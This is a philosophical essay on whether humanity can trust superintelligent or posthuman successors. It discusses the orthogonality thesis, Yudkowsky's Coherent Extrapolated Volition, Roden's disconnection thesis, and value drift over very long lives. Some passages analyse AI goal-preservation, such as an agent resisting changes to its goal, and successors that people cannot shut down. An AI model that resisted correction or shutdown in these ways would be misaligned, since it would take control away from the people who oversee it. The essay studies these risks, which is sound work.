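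The best evidence for a link between intelligence and goodness comes from human history. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, J. Storrs Hall argues that people have become better because they have become smarter, and he expects machines to develop a morality beyond our own. But even if he is right about people, they began with sympathy, shame and a wish to get on with their neighbours. The woman who gave up pork when she learned about pig farms already cared about animals. History gives us very little evidence of how the same facts would affect a mind that had never cared about such things.

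### Park benches and the orthogonality thesis

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a superintelligence that finds moral truths will act on them. A counterexample comes from the same debate, in which Bostrom thought a superintelligence could care only about making as many park benches as possible, though he could not see why anyone would build one like that.

Suppose somebody shows this machine a flawless proof that benches are worthless when nobody is left to sit on them. It could follow the proof, improve it and get full marks in an ethics exam. But it chooses between plans by counting the benches each would produce, so a plan in which it stops making them scores badly. Yudkowsky was right that such a mind would find every sound objection to its conduct, but those objections would not make it stop.

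Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. His examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating digits of pi forever. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

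Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom did not want to depend on that view. He pointed out that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a mind might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

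Many philosophers disagree with Hume about moral beliefs, but internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation not to do it, doesn't rescue Yudkowsky's argument. The view has some plausibility, since most people would doubt a man who called eating meat wrong and then ordered a steak without any reluctance. But if internalists are right, a bench-maker with no such motivation makes no moral judgements, however much it knows about ours. If they are wrong, it can judge that it is doing wrong and keep going. Yudkowsky's argument requires that the kind of understanding that comes with intelligence also motivates, and he gave no reason to think it does.

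Moral realists, who believe that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, can fairly object that Bostrom's argument relies on a narrow definition of intelligence. Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He might be superb at planning, but Parfit thought him irrational, and a realist can say that a fully rational mind would see why it should not fill the universe with benches. Bostrom took no position on whether Parfit was right, but argued that a mind could be very powerful without being rational in this fuller sense. Humans therefore could not infer from a successor's intelligence that it was rational in that sense, and would have to find out some other way before they trusted it.

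A better realist reply is that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely. Many minds that became great scientists by questioning their assumptions might end up questioning their goals too. But Gallow found that agents have some tendency to preserve their existing desires. Settling the question would require evidence about how real artificial minds develop, and there was hardly any in 1998. Paul Christiano, who takes the case for AI successors seriously, also denies that intelligence brings goodness by itself.

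### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky dates his mistake to the age of sixteen and says he did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. He then began trying to work out how to make a superintelligence benevolent on purpose. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he treated whether such a mind would be helpful or hostile as an open question and described design features meant to make it helpful. By 2016, in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016), he was listing among his premises that moral internalism is false.

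In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky traces his error mainly to how he understood the word "should". He had thought of it as inherently compelling, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be compelled to do it. He had also assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel an arbitrary mind must be what people mean by "right". His third mistake was to base a plan on something he didn't understand. He had decided that morality was too hard for humans and was probably connected with the mystery of consciousness, and he concluded that humans needed a superintelligence to solve it. He came to think that you cannot make clever plans around something that fundamentally confuses you.

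By January 2009, when he wrote *Value is Fragile*, he held almost the opposite position. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. In one of his examples, a mind that has every human value but never gets bored might find the single best experience available and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might keep the feelings people enjoy but lose the idea that they should be about something, so that it felt it had made a great discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither.

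Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share and whose life stories he could never understand, and that this is how the future looks if things go right. He once held the cosmopolitan view that alien minds would find their own worthwhile goals without our help. He later argued that the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, which most possible minds would not have. He could therefore accept premise 1 and still welcome a successor, provided its values descended from ours in the right way.

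The examples are vivid, but they all involve a mind that lacks something important and that nobody can stop from remaking everything. A future in which many different minds each have some power might be less bleak. Yudkowsky mostly states his conclusion, and says that the full case is spread across about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts. If small differences in values are so dangerous, it is also hard to see why they would be dangerous only between humans and machines. Two people's values differ, and so do one person's at twenty and at seventy, so anyone who rejects posthumans because value is fragile has to ask whether that fragility also undermines premise 3.

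### Borrowing a successor's wisdom

Between his change of mind and that essay, Yudkowsky proposed a way to benefit from a superintelligence's judgement without trusting its values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested giving it the goal of doing what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had had longer to grow up together. The superintelligence would estimate those wishes and act on them.

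He explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Later Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred became more like the person he hopes to be, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

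Yudkowsky calls the gap between Fred and his improved self "distance". It is short if Fred would agree as soon as someone explained, longer if he would first need years of education, and longest if he would find his improved self's wishes incomprehensible. The AI should act on distant wishes only with great caution, and it should heed distant warnings more readily than distant instructions. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but quite a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely.

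The 2004 scheme resembles the 1998 argument in that the successor pursues something nobody can yet describe. In 1998 this was whatever is truly good, which Yudkowsky hoped any intelligent mind would care about. In 2004 it was whatever people would want on reflection, and the designers would have to make the AI care about it. The AI would have something to look for even if there were no moral truths, because human brains would still exist. If there were a moral argument that any open-minded person would accept, the extrapolation should find that too. Yudkowsky stressed that he had not solved the technical problem of giving an AI this goal or any other, and that the designers' good intentions would be irrelevant if nobody solved it.

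### What if people would not agree?

The main objection is that there may be no single thing humanity would want. People start with different values, and thinking harder might make those values differ more. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to care about being good. The other 80% might then approve a rule letting anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. He called this "a real possibility" under his proposal.

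When a reader said this made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky refused to write a list of rights into the starting design. He thought that would amount to the programmers taking over the world, and he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He would allow at most a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. After a no, the programmers could try again from a different starting point, with perhaps three tries in all, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3).

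The Last Judge would struggle to tell a good future from a bad one because, if moral progress is real, both will contain things that shock us. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including most abolitionists, who would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might well have rejected that future.

Learning can change what people want as well as how they get it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain kind of simulated world could die out completely. Suppose enough education would turn the hunter into the scientist. The AI could then serve the hunter as he is, mistakes included, or serve a scientist whose ambitions mean nothing to him. If it chose the scientist, the hunter would be in much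 the same position as someone whose future belongs to a posthuman, except that the scientist has a claim to be the hunter's improved self.

### A reason that nobody could check

Yudkowsky stopped trusting superintelligence because he changed his mind about what "should" means. He had no new evidence about superintelligences, since nobody had built one. His exception to premise 2 had always rested on a theory of morality, and he claimed to know about the successors only what that theory implied. The distrust in *Value is Fragile* also depends heavily on theory.

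In 2004 Yudkowsky could still imagine giving the world to a volition that nobody alive could understand, but he added that "I would want there to be a comprehensible reason". This rule is weaker than premise 2 because it requires people to understand why they should trust a successor, but not what it will want. It may be too weak. His 1998 reason was easy to understand, but nobody could have tested it on a superintelligence until one existed, and by then it might have been too late to take back control.

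## Roden's argument that posthumans cannot be judged in advance

The philosopher David Roden thinks that Yudkowsky's difficulty affects every judgement about posthumans, hopeful or fearful. He concludes that people have an interest in bringing posthumans about. Both sides of the debate on human enhancement tend to picture our successors as upgraded or degraded versions of ourselves. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), Roden objects that humans cannot anticipate how posthumans will assess the world.

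### What makes a successor posthuman

Roden starts from what he calls the Wide Human, the system of people and everything that depends on them while contributing something in return. It includes cities, languages, toothbrushes and pet pigs. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) counts a being as posthuman if technical change has enabled it to leave this system and function outside it, or if it descends from a being that did so. He compares posthumans to animals that have gone feral.

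Posthumans can descend from humans biologically or wholly through technology, as an AI designed by other AIs would. Only agents count as posthuman, because otherwise every discarded phone would become posthuman when it stopped being useful. In 2013 Roden thought that existing AI did not qualify either, since people had to build, maintain and power it.

Roden's definition differs from the usual idea of a posthuman as a being with enormous capacities. A woman with vastly enhanced intelligence who still worked at a bank would not be posthuman. A colony of machines no cleverer than people might be, if it mined its own metal and built new machines itself. The definition fits premise 2 rather well, because people will find it very hard to call back a successor that no longer needs anything from them.

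The definition leaves open what posthumans would be like. If being human meant having some essential property, such as the capacity for moral choice, people could evaluate each route to posthumanity by asking what part of that essence it removed. Roden can't use this test because he thinks of humanity as something like a biological species, a population of varied individuals with no defining essence. Someone could still object that successors incapable of affection would be a terrible loss, but she would need to know that posthumans would be incapable of affection, which she can't infer from the idea of disconnection.

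### Must every agent think as we do?

Some philosophers think that people can already know a good deal about posthuman minds. On what Roden calls the bounded view, every possible agent must meet certain conditions, which humans can discover by reflecting on their own agency. Posthumans would be agents, so they would meet these conditions too. Daryl Wennemann, for instance, holds that an agent must be able to justify its actions by reasons and shared norms. Posthumans might then have steel bodies and peculiar habits, but they would still be social beings who probably talked to one another.

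On Roden's unbounded view, nobody can work out by reflection what all agents must be like, so people will have to wait for evidence. For example, Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, imagines people thinking together without language in a shared virtual reality. They use continuously varying images, in which even the tiniest variation can carry meaning. If this worked better than talking, they might give up language, and with it the kind of belief or desire that a sentence can express. They would no longer believe that Lima is the capital of Peru or want to go there, though they might do something else that served them just as well.

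Even if the bounded view were true, it would reassure people less than one might expect, because we could know that a successor will have reasons without knowing what those reasons will be. Slave owners, for example, justified themselves to one another with reasons and shared norms.

### Davidson on beliefs and desires

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave an argument that would limit how strange a successor's motives could be. He asked how someone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary or a translator. Suppose a linguist hears a man say the same word whenever it rains. She can translate it as "rain" only if she assumes that he has noticed the rain. Without some assumptions about what he believes, she can't work out what his word means.

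She therefore has to assume that he is mostly right about what is in front of him and that his beliefs mostly fit together. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into these two parts, correspondence and coherence.

Desires raise the same difficulty. If the man puts up an umbrella, he probably wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep the rain off. But he would do the same if he wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas attract rain. We can rule out the second explanation only by assuming that his beliefs about umbrellas are fairly sensible.

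For Davidson, then, an interpreter must use charity to find beliefs and desires in anyone. He allowed that people make mistakes and want odd things, but an interpreter can identify these only against a background of agreement. If no interpreter could find a creature largely rational and largely right by the interpreter's own standards, there would be no grounds for saying that it had beliefs or desires, so his view rules out wholly uninterpretable motives.

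Davidson also argued that thought requires language, as Roden explains in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*. He held that to believe something, one must understand that one could be mistaken. This requires a concept of belief, which one can have only by interpreting others in a shared language. For example, a dog seems to know that its master is home. If the master is also president of the bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thought we cannot settle such questions about a creature that cannot speak.

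Many people will think this shows the limits of Davidson's method rather than the limits of dogs. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, finds that Davidson's work has a persistent bias toward drawing conclusions about the mind from considerations about language.

If Davidson was right, strong unknowability is false of motives, because anything that really had motives would be open to interpretation. Someone who fears posthumans can accept this and still be afraid. A successor that failed Davidson's test could rearrange the planet without wanting anything in his sense, just as an avalanche kills people without having motives, and premise 2 could cover agents whose behaviour nobody can make sense of. A successor that passed the test would have to agree with us about a great many ordinary things, such as rain, rocks and arithmetic, but it could still disagree about whether to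 keep us alive.

### Who is doing the interpreting?

Roden replies that "interpretable in principle" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the interpreter. A tax return that baffles a child may be clear to an accountant, and a being with a million times the accountant's memory could interpret things that she could not. If any possible interpreter counts, Davidson's test rules out very little, and it doesn't assure humans that they could learn the motives of a being that has them. If only present-day humans count, whether a posthuman has a mind depends on how clever those humans are.

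The philosopher Robert Brandom tried to say what an interpreter is. He described a community whose members keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say or do. To explain how such a community could arise among animals that did not yet have thoughts, he began with simple cases, such as a ticket-taker who opens the door for people with tickets. Roden, following Anandi Hattiangadi, objects that this behaviour fits too many rules. The rule might be to admit everyone with a ticket, or only ticket-holders born within five miles. It might even be to admit nobody, in which case the ticket-taker breaks it every time he opens the door. Only someone who can already interpret him can say which rule he is following, so Brandom has assumed the ability he set out to explain.

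This is a good objection to treating Davidson's or Brandom's theory as a guarantee that all future minds will be interpretable, but it does not show that uninterpretable minds are possible. Roden accepts that people interpret one another, and says only that these theories leave us ignorant of what interpretation is and how far it could extend.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Roden goes further in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, a short paper that turns Davidson's own views against the idea that every agent is interpretable. He describes a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make changes as fine as it likes to any part of itself and remain an agent that can do this. If it had unpleasant memories of the taste of milk, it would not need therapy, because it could find and cut the connections in its brain that linked milk to those memories. Roden took the idea from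 Omohundro's paper on AI drives.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Every mental event is also a physical event, but no strict laws connect physical descriptions of a mind to its beliefs and desires. (This is Davidson's view.)
2. A hyperplastic agent that planned to alter itself could predict the physical result but could not infer what it would then believe or want.
3. It therefore could not use the ideas of belief and desire to plan its own future.
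4. Other agents could not use those ideas to predict it either, since it might undo any pattern they had noticed.
5. So humans could not interpret it without giving up the concepts they use to understand themselves.

Step 2 is too quick, because a useful prediction doesn't require a strict law. No strict law connects whisky with bad decisions, but a barman can still usefully predict how it will affect a customer's judgment. Roden answers that rough rules work only for creatures whose design stays fairly constant, and a hyperplastic agent's design need not stay constant. But such an agent may have good reasons to keep some of its design the same. Omohundro's chess robot would resist a change to its goal, and a hyperplastic agent that cared about anything for long would likewise protect whatever part of its design made it care.

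Roden himself supposes that the agent would follow an agenda when it altered itself, though he thinks the agenda would have to concern physical states rather than beliefs or values. But if an observer saw that every alteration helped to protect the same lump of crystal, she would have fairly good reason to say that the agent wanted to protect it, and the agenda would be hard to distinguish from a desire.

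In the later paper *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) treats hyperplasticity as an ideal limit that may be impossible in worlds like ours. The example weakens our confidence that agency must look familiar, as he intends, but it cannot show how likely hyperplastic successors are.

In his 2013 paper, by contrast, he denies that anyone has grounds for calling posthumans uninterpretable in principle. Such a claim would require a fixed human nature that could never understand them, and he does not believe in fixed natures. This reasoning is not entirely convincing, because cats can't learn algebra whether or not they have a fixed nature. He argues more convincingly that the technology that made posthumans might also make go-betweens, such as people who could think both in sentences and in the posthuman way, and that "Posthuman Studies" might then become a real subject.

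Across the papers, Roden's position only partly supports people who defend strong unknowability. He thinks posthumans might be baffling or might be quite easy to talk to, and that no one can say which beforehand.

### The posthuman impasse

In 2010 Roden described the resulting problem, which he called the posthuman impasse, as a duty to evaluate something that we cannot evaluate. People can try to account for posthumans by assessing the ethics of helping to create them, but this seems impossible. The alternative, which seems irresponsible, is to discount posthumans and consider only what technology will do to humans and modestly enhanced humans.

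The 2013 paper offers a way out, which goes roughly like this:

1. What people do now with technology might eventually produce posthumans.
2. The results could be wonderful or dreadful, so people have a strong interest in evaluating them.
3. They cannot evaluate a posthuman condition before it exists.
4. They may be able to evaluate it afterwards.
5. So they have an interest in making posthumans, or in becoming posthuman themselves.

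For step 3, Roden relies on the idea that disconnection is "diachronically emergent". This means that it would result from a process over time, and that nobody could infer the outcome from the starting conditions without letting the process run. After seeing it happen once, people could predict similar cases from similar causes. Roden contrasts our situation with that of Charles Stross, whose novel *Accelerando* describes an economy of software agents that trade too fast for conscious beings to keep up and grind inhabited planets into something more productive. As the author, Stross can make this world dreadful, but people who met real posthumans would have no author to tell them how to feel about them.

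Roden is probably right that nobody could foresee everything that matters about posthumans, but step 3 requires a stronger claim. No one had exploded an atomic bomb before July 1945, but the physicists who built the first one knew that such a bomb could destroy a city. Something unprecedented can have some morally important effects that are easy to foresee. If the designers of a new kind of mind gave it no capacity for pain, or gave it a goal that required all the world's fresh water, people could begin to evaluate it before switching it on.

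### Why Roden rejects a precautionary ban

An obvious response to the impasse is to forbid anything that might lead to posthumans. Under the precautionary principle, people who want to do something potentially disastrous must show that it is safe. Nobody could show that a disconnection was safe before it happened, so the principle seems to rule it out.

Roden replies that a very strict precautionary principle would forbid almost everything. If people may not do anything whose long-term effects are uncertain, they may neither develop advanced technology nor give it up, since they depend on it so heavily that abandoning it could be just as disastrous. A usable principle must require some evidence of harm before it forbids anything, and Roden thinks this evidence will not appear until the technology is nearly ready. Modern programming languages build on work in formal logic by George Boole and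 Gottlob Frege, but no Victorian forecaster could have predicted from their books how computers would change the world. On this view, even cautious people must develop technologies far enough to see which ones are dangerous.

This is a reasonable case against banning whole fields of research, but it only justifies research up to the point of disconnection. Someone who needs to know whether a technology could produce a disconnection can stop once she finds out that it could. To learn whether posthuman lives are any good, on Roden's account, she would have to go through with the disconnection, and his reply to the precautionary principle gives her no reason to do that.

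### Experiments that nobody can undo

An interest in knowing something does not always give a person a reason to find out. A man who picks a strange mushroom has a strong interest in knowing whether it is poisonous, but that does not give him a reason to find out by eating it.

Information is useful for a decision when it arrives in time to affect it. Let p be the probability that a certain kind of posthuman would turn out well, G the gain if it did and L the loss if it did not, and count doing nothing as zero. If people create these posthumans and can't take it back, the expected value is

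pG − (1 − p)L.

They will find out afterwards whether they chose well, but this adds nothing to the sum because they can no longer act on it. Now suppose that they could run a trial at cost c, learn the truth and stop if the news was bad. The expected value would be

pG − c,

which is better whenever c is less than (1 − p)L. With p = 0.9, G = 100, L = 2,000 and c = 5, the irreversible experiment is worth −110 and the reversible one 85.

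The comparison doesn't depend on the exact value of p, which Roden could fairly say nobody knows. Any reasonable chance of disaster makes the ability to stop very valuable. But his definition makes stopping difficult, because a being that people can shut down by withdrawing their support has not disconnected. A disconnected being would not be invincible, but it could still be hard to get rid of, like the feral rabbits that Australians can shoot but have been trying to eradicate since the nineteenth century.

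Roden claims only that people have an interest in making posthumans, and he says that other reasons could weigh against doing so. The information gained from making them would also be useful to anyone who faced a similar decision later, though whether anyone would face one depends on how the first experiment went.

### Becoming a little posthuman

Roden's 2010 paper suggests a gentler approach, in which people could learn what posthumans might be like by testing enhancement technologies, making new kinds of art, and writing fiction and philosophy. They would then already be "becoming just a little posthuman" when they judge. Disconnection might come slowly, over many human lifetimes, and some of those who thought in images might keep enough language to talk to everyone else.

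A trial of the shared virtual reality could start with volunteers who spend an afternoon in it and then go home. They could report whether they enjoyed it, and their friends could check whether they were still kind to their children. This would be far better evidence than we could get by reasoning alone.

The evidence might not carry over to larger changes, though. After an afternoon without language, the volunteers still know little about a life without it, or about a society in which nobody had ever learned to speak. A long series of small changes can also be irreversible even if each one is easy to reverse, because someone has to want to go back, and a person who has changed a little may want to change a little more. Similarly, the better a go-between understood posthumans, the less confident other people could be that the go-between still saw things from a human point of view.

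### Judging by changed standards

The philosopher L. A. Paul examines this kind of choice in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines a person who has the chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and say it is wonderful, but that she can't understand what it is like until she becomes one herself. She does not know how much she would value the experience. It might also change her preferences, and then she would have to decide whether to go by her current preferences or her later ones. Paul thinks having a first child can put people in the same position.

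Her friends' enthusiasm is hard to interpret for the same reason as the approval of Yudkowsky's imagined victim. They may have discovered that being a vampire is good, or they may just have acquired a vampire's tastes.

Paul suggests that someone could still rationally choose such an experience if she wanted to discover what her new life and preferences would be. This is close to Roden's interest in finding out about posthumans. But curiosity is a better reason for a choice that mainly affects oneself. Unlike new parents, the first posthumans would also have no predecessors to ask.

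By 2018 Roden had acknowledged the problem of changed standards. He wrote that people cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting their own deliberation, because the change would affect who was entitled to take part in the decision. Becoming posthuman therefore doesn't resolve the impasse as easily as the 2013 argument suggested.

Holm's pessimism about judging a posthuman future, in the 2016 Erasmus Lecture, sounds like step 3 of Roden's argument. But the two differ if the obstacle is that humans and posthumans have no common standard for comparing their lives. Roden's solution works best if people are only missing facts, since they could learn those from real posthumans. Without a common standard, people could meet posthumans without reducing Holm's difficulty at all.

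Someone who makes posthumans and stays human keeps her present standards but may never understand what she has made. If she becomes posthuman instead, she may understand posthumans very well, but she can't assume that she will judge them by anything she now cares about. This is a serious problem for people who want to become posthuman so that they won't have to trust a stranger with the future.

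## The person who lives for a million years

Vernor Vinge wanted to live forever, but unlike most people who hope to see the far future themselves, he did not think he could do so as the person he was. In his 1998 replies to his critics, he wrote that he could imagine living a thousand years or even ten thousand, but that to live a million he would have to become something much greater. He didn't object to this, but it meant that the goal was not quite what it might have seemed in the past.

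According to premise 3, a person should distrust other successors but not their own continued self. If Vinge was right, whoever controls the future in a million years will be enormously different from anyone alive now, even if it is one of us.

### Growing or going round in circles

Vinge described the difficulty in *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he imagined the best outcome people could ask for. Humans become their own successors and live as long as the universe allows. But after a few thousand years, a mind that stayed at the same capacity would look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person". A mind that kept growing would avoid this, but Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could eventually have with the soul it had been.

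Vinge returned to the subject in his 1995 interview with Kevin Kelly. He said that a person who became a million or a billion times bigger would resemble her old self about as much as she now resembles the fertilised egg she came from, and that this was "beginning to sound like death again". Kelly replied that it sounded like birth. Vinge agreed, but said it would still be the end of Kevin Kelly.

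One difference between the two cases is that a fertilised egg has no wishes that growing up could thwart. A woman of forty may want her daughter to be safe and the rainforests to survive. If she grows into a being that cares about neither, her wishes will go unfulfilled, even if that being is doing well.

Vinge also compared a person to a thimbleful of indigo dye. The dye would turn a bath blue and leave a trace in a swimming pool, but nobody could find it in the Atlantic. All of the dye would still be there, and the 1993 essay similarly describes the later being as everything the original was, but vastly more.

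Whether such dilution is bad for the original person depends on whether her old concerns compete with the new ones. A being with a billion interests could still look after one family with little effort. But if it had to choose between the rainforests and ten thousand projects the woman had never heard of, her wish might have almost no effect on its decision.

### A world without separate selves

Vinge included with his 1998 replies an essay he wrote for a British science fiction convention in 1996. It is one of his more hopeful pictures of posthuman life, but it makes premise 3 difficult even to state.

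He thought people find evolution frightening because they picture one animal killing another. Bacteria also compete, but very different types pass genes to one another, so a failed strain's useful genes can survive in others. Similarly, when a corporation fails, hardly anyone dies, and the staff take what they know to their next jobs.

Vinge imagined a worldwide network of billions of minds that compete in this gentler way. Some would have a recognisable identity, for instance because slow connections separated them from the rest, but both would keep changing. Large minds would form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size. He admitted this was frightening, since it undermines "the notion of persistent self", but he thought such a world need not be cruel.

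Suppose a woman in this world merges with a stranger for a month to design a bridge. When they separate, each keeps some of the other's memories, and she finds that she likes his music and is no longer impatient. After ten thousand such mergers, parts of her character may be spread across many minds, none of which has much more of it than the others. There might then be no answer to which of them should control the future on her behalf, even if everything she valued was still somewhere in the network.

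She could refuse to merge with anyone. But if merged minds are much better at solving problems, the people who stay separate may not end up in control.

### Elina Makropulos

The philosopher Bernard Williams had reached a similar dilemma in a 1973 essay on the tedium of immortality. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who is 342 years old because she has been drinking an elixir of life. She has been forty-two for three centuries and has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. In the end she refuses the elixir and dies.

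Williams thought that Elina's problem was more than bad luck, because everything that could happen to a woman of her character, and make sense to her, had already happened. He argued that people have a reason to go on living because of what he called categorical desires, which do not depend on the assumption that they will be alive. A man wants his dinner only on the assumption that he will be alive to be hungry, but his desire to finish a book can itself be a reason to stay alive. Williams thought that a person of fixed character would eventually run out of categorical desires.

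Williams set two conditions on an endless life worth hoping for. The person who lives it must be me, and the state in which I survive must be suitably related to the aims I now have in wanting to survive. If a person tried to avoid boredom by changing her character every few centuries, her life might meet the first condition, but it is hard to see how it would meet the second.

The argument about boredom is not very strong. Elina had to hide her age and watch everyone she loved die, which would make most people miserable even if they were never bored. The philosopher John Martin Fischer objected that many pleasures, such as music and good food, do not wear out if enough time passes between them. The world would also keep producing new things to be interested in.

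Premise 3 depends much more on Williams's second condition. Someone may enjoy every day of a million years and still end up with none of the aims that made her want to live that long, and what she does with the future will depend on the aims she has by then.

### Death forward

Alexander Chislenko, who also commented on Vinge's ideas in 1998, called this kind of loss "death forward". He wrote that changing a familiar thing beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if every change is an improvement. He thought the problem was subjective and needed a subjective solution, which was to give up the outdated idea of a static identity and "think of yourself as a process".

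Thinking of oneself as a process may well be good advice for someone who is frightened of change, because she will not expect to stay the same, any more than she expects a river to contain the same water. But it does not help her predict what she will want later, since one continuous process could begin with a nurse and end, a hundred thousand years later, with a tyrant.

It also weakens the contrast that premise 3 needs. Families, scientific traditions and species are processes too. If a connecting process is enough for her to accept a future self who is almost nothing like her, she needs a further reason to reject a descendant connected to her by a different process.

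### The arithmetic of staying the same

Very small changes add up over a million years. The following arithmetic is only illustrative, since nobody knows how fast a person's values would change over centuries. Suppose that a fraction *r* of a person's values carries over from each century to the next. After *n* centuries, the fraction left is

*rⁿ*.

If *r* is 99% per century, she still has about 90% of her present values after a thousand years and about 37% after ten thousand. After a million years, or ten thousand centuries, the fraction left is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero.

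We can also work backwards. To keep half of her values for a million years, she needs *r* to satisfy

*r*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = ½,

which allows a loss of only about 0.007% per century. If she had a thousand separate values, she could afford at first to lose one of them roughly every 1,400 years. Many people lose more than that between school and retirement.

She can use the same arithmetic to compare her future self with other heirs. A machine might share only 60% of her present values but never change them. Her future self would be closer to her present values than the machine for about 5,100 years, after which the machine would be closer. On these numbers, premise 3 is reasonable advice for the next few thousand years but poor advice for the far future.

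The model leaves out several things, some of which would improve her prospects. It gives every value the same importance and the same chance of being lost, though a few central ones might be much more durable than the rest. It also omits what replaces the lost values. Most importantly, it counts every change as a loss, even changes she would endorse on reflection.

Suppose she would endorse 99 out of every 100 changes. Then she would regret losing only 0.01% of her values a century, and about 37% would escape that loss even after a million years. That is much better, but it depends on which self endorses the changes. If each century's self approves only the changes that lead to the next, today's self has approved only the first step. A woman of thirty may be glad to become who she will be at forty, and at forty she may be glad to become who she will be at fifty, yet at thirty she might be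 appalled to meet herself at ninety.

The model also assumes that she does nothing to stop the changes. If the loss began at 1% and halved every century, as she got better at preventing it, she would keep about 98% of her values forever. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a person who could edit her own mind might protect what she most cared about. She could also store a copy of herself as she is now, wake it every thousand years and ask for its opinion. But the copy, like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, might be shocked by real improvements.

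Self-protection also offers a way out of Vinge's dilemma. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a mind could become vastly more intelligent while its final values stay fixed. It would not repeat itself, because it would always have new knowledge and methods. It is less clear whether a human mind could grow like this, since people who learn a great deal often come to want different things.

Premise 3 has a further problem. If technicians could keep a person's values fixed for a million years, they could presumably do the same for a machine with her values, or for a copy of her that she did not regard as herself. Such an heir would be as predictable as she was, so she would have no reason to prefer preserving herself, except that she is herself.

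### How much change should she risk?

Philosophers who write about radical enhancement have mostly asked whether the same person would survive it. Weir imagines a patient who is about to have half her brain replaced with powerful silicon circuits. She knows that someone will wake up with many of her traits, and wants to know whether it will be her. If people are like nations, this question may have no definite answer, although intuitively it must have one. Historians could know everything that happened in 1066 and still have to decide, partly arbitrarily, whether England after the Conquest was the same nation as before.

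Transhumanists seem to need both views at once. Weir considers several ways out of this dilemma, but the objections to them show how much is uncertain.

One response is to accept that a person is only a pattern and go on valuing survival anyway. Ernest Sosa compares this to someone who loves cubes and discovers that a cube is just a solid with six square faces. She need not stop valuing cubes, and should start to value such solids. Weir replies with the example of someone who treasures amethyst because he thinks it prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he can sensibly value it less.

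It is unclear which of these people a transhumanist resembles. The amethyst collector wanted the stone for a power it turned out not to have. If people wanted to survive because they believed they had indivisible souls, they would be in the same position. But many people who have never believed in souls are afraid of dying, and they may be more like the woman who loves cubes.

David Lewis tried to show that caring about psychological continuity is the same as caring about survival. He treated a person as a series of stages in time, linked by psychological relations, and applied this to Methuselah, who in the Bible lives for 969 years. If Methuselah's late stages have too little connection with his early ones, Lewis was willing to say that more than one person had lived that life. He admitted that where one draws the line is more or less arbitrary. Weir thinks nothing important can depend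 on an arbitrary line, and a million-year life would contain many places to draw it.

The other main response keeps the intuitive view and argues that people would survive the change. David Chalmers asks us to imagine replacing a patient's brain with silicon circuits, one hundredth at a time. He argues that she would survive the first replacement, since otherwise the everyday death of brain cells might be killing people without anyone noticing. Each later step is effectively the same, so she should survive them all.

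Weir objects that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not all of it. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, do what the old tissue did, but saying that this preserves the person assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Weir also reports two objections from Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider. The patient's family might be sure that she had survived, but they would be equally sure if someone had swapped her for a perfect replica. There might also be consciousness at every moment of the process without it being the same person's throughout.

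Schneider developed her doubts in *Artificial You* (2019). If a person is a pattern, she asks, which changes can the pattern survive? Radical enhancement alters the pattern on purpose, so those who hold this view cannot reassure the patient just by promising to preserve it. They have to say how much alteration is too much, and why. Schneider advises people to be humble about such questions before they decide to enhance themselves. This seems right, but philosophers may not agree on the answers within a person's lifetime.

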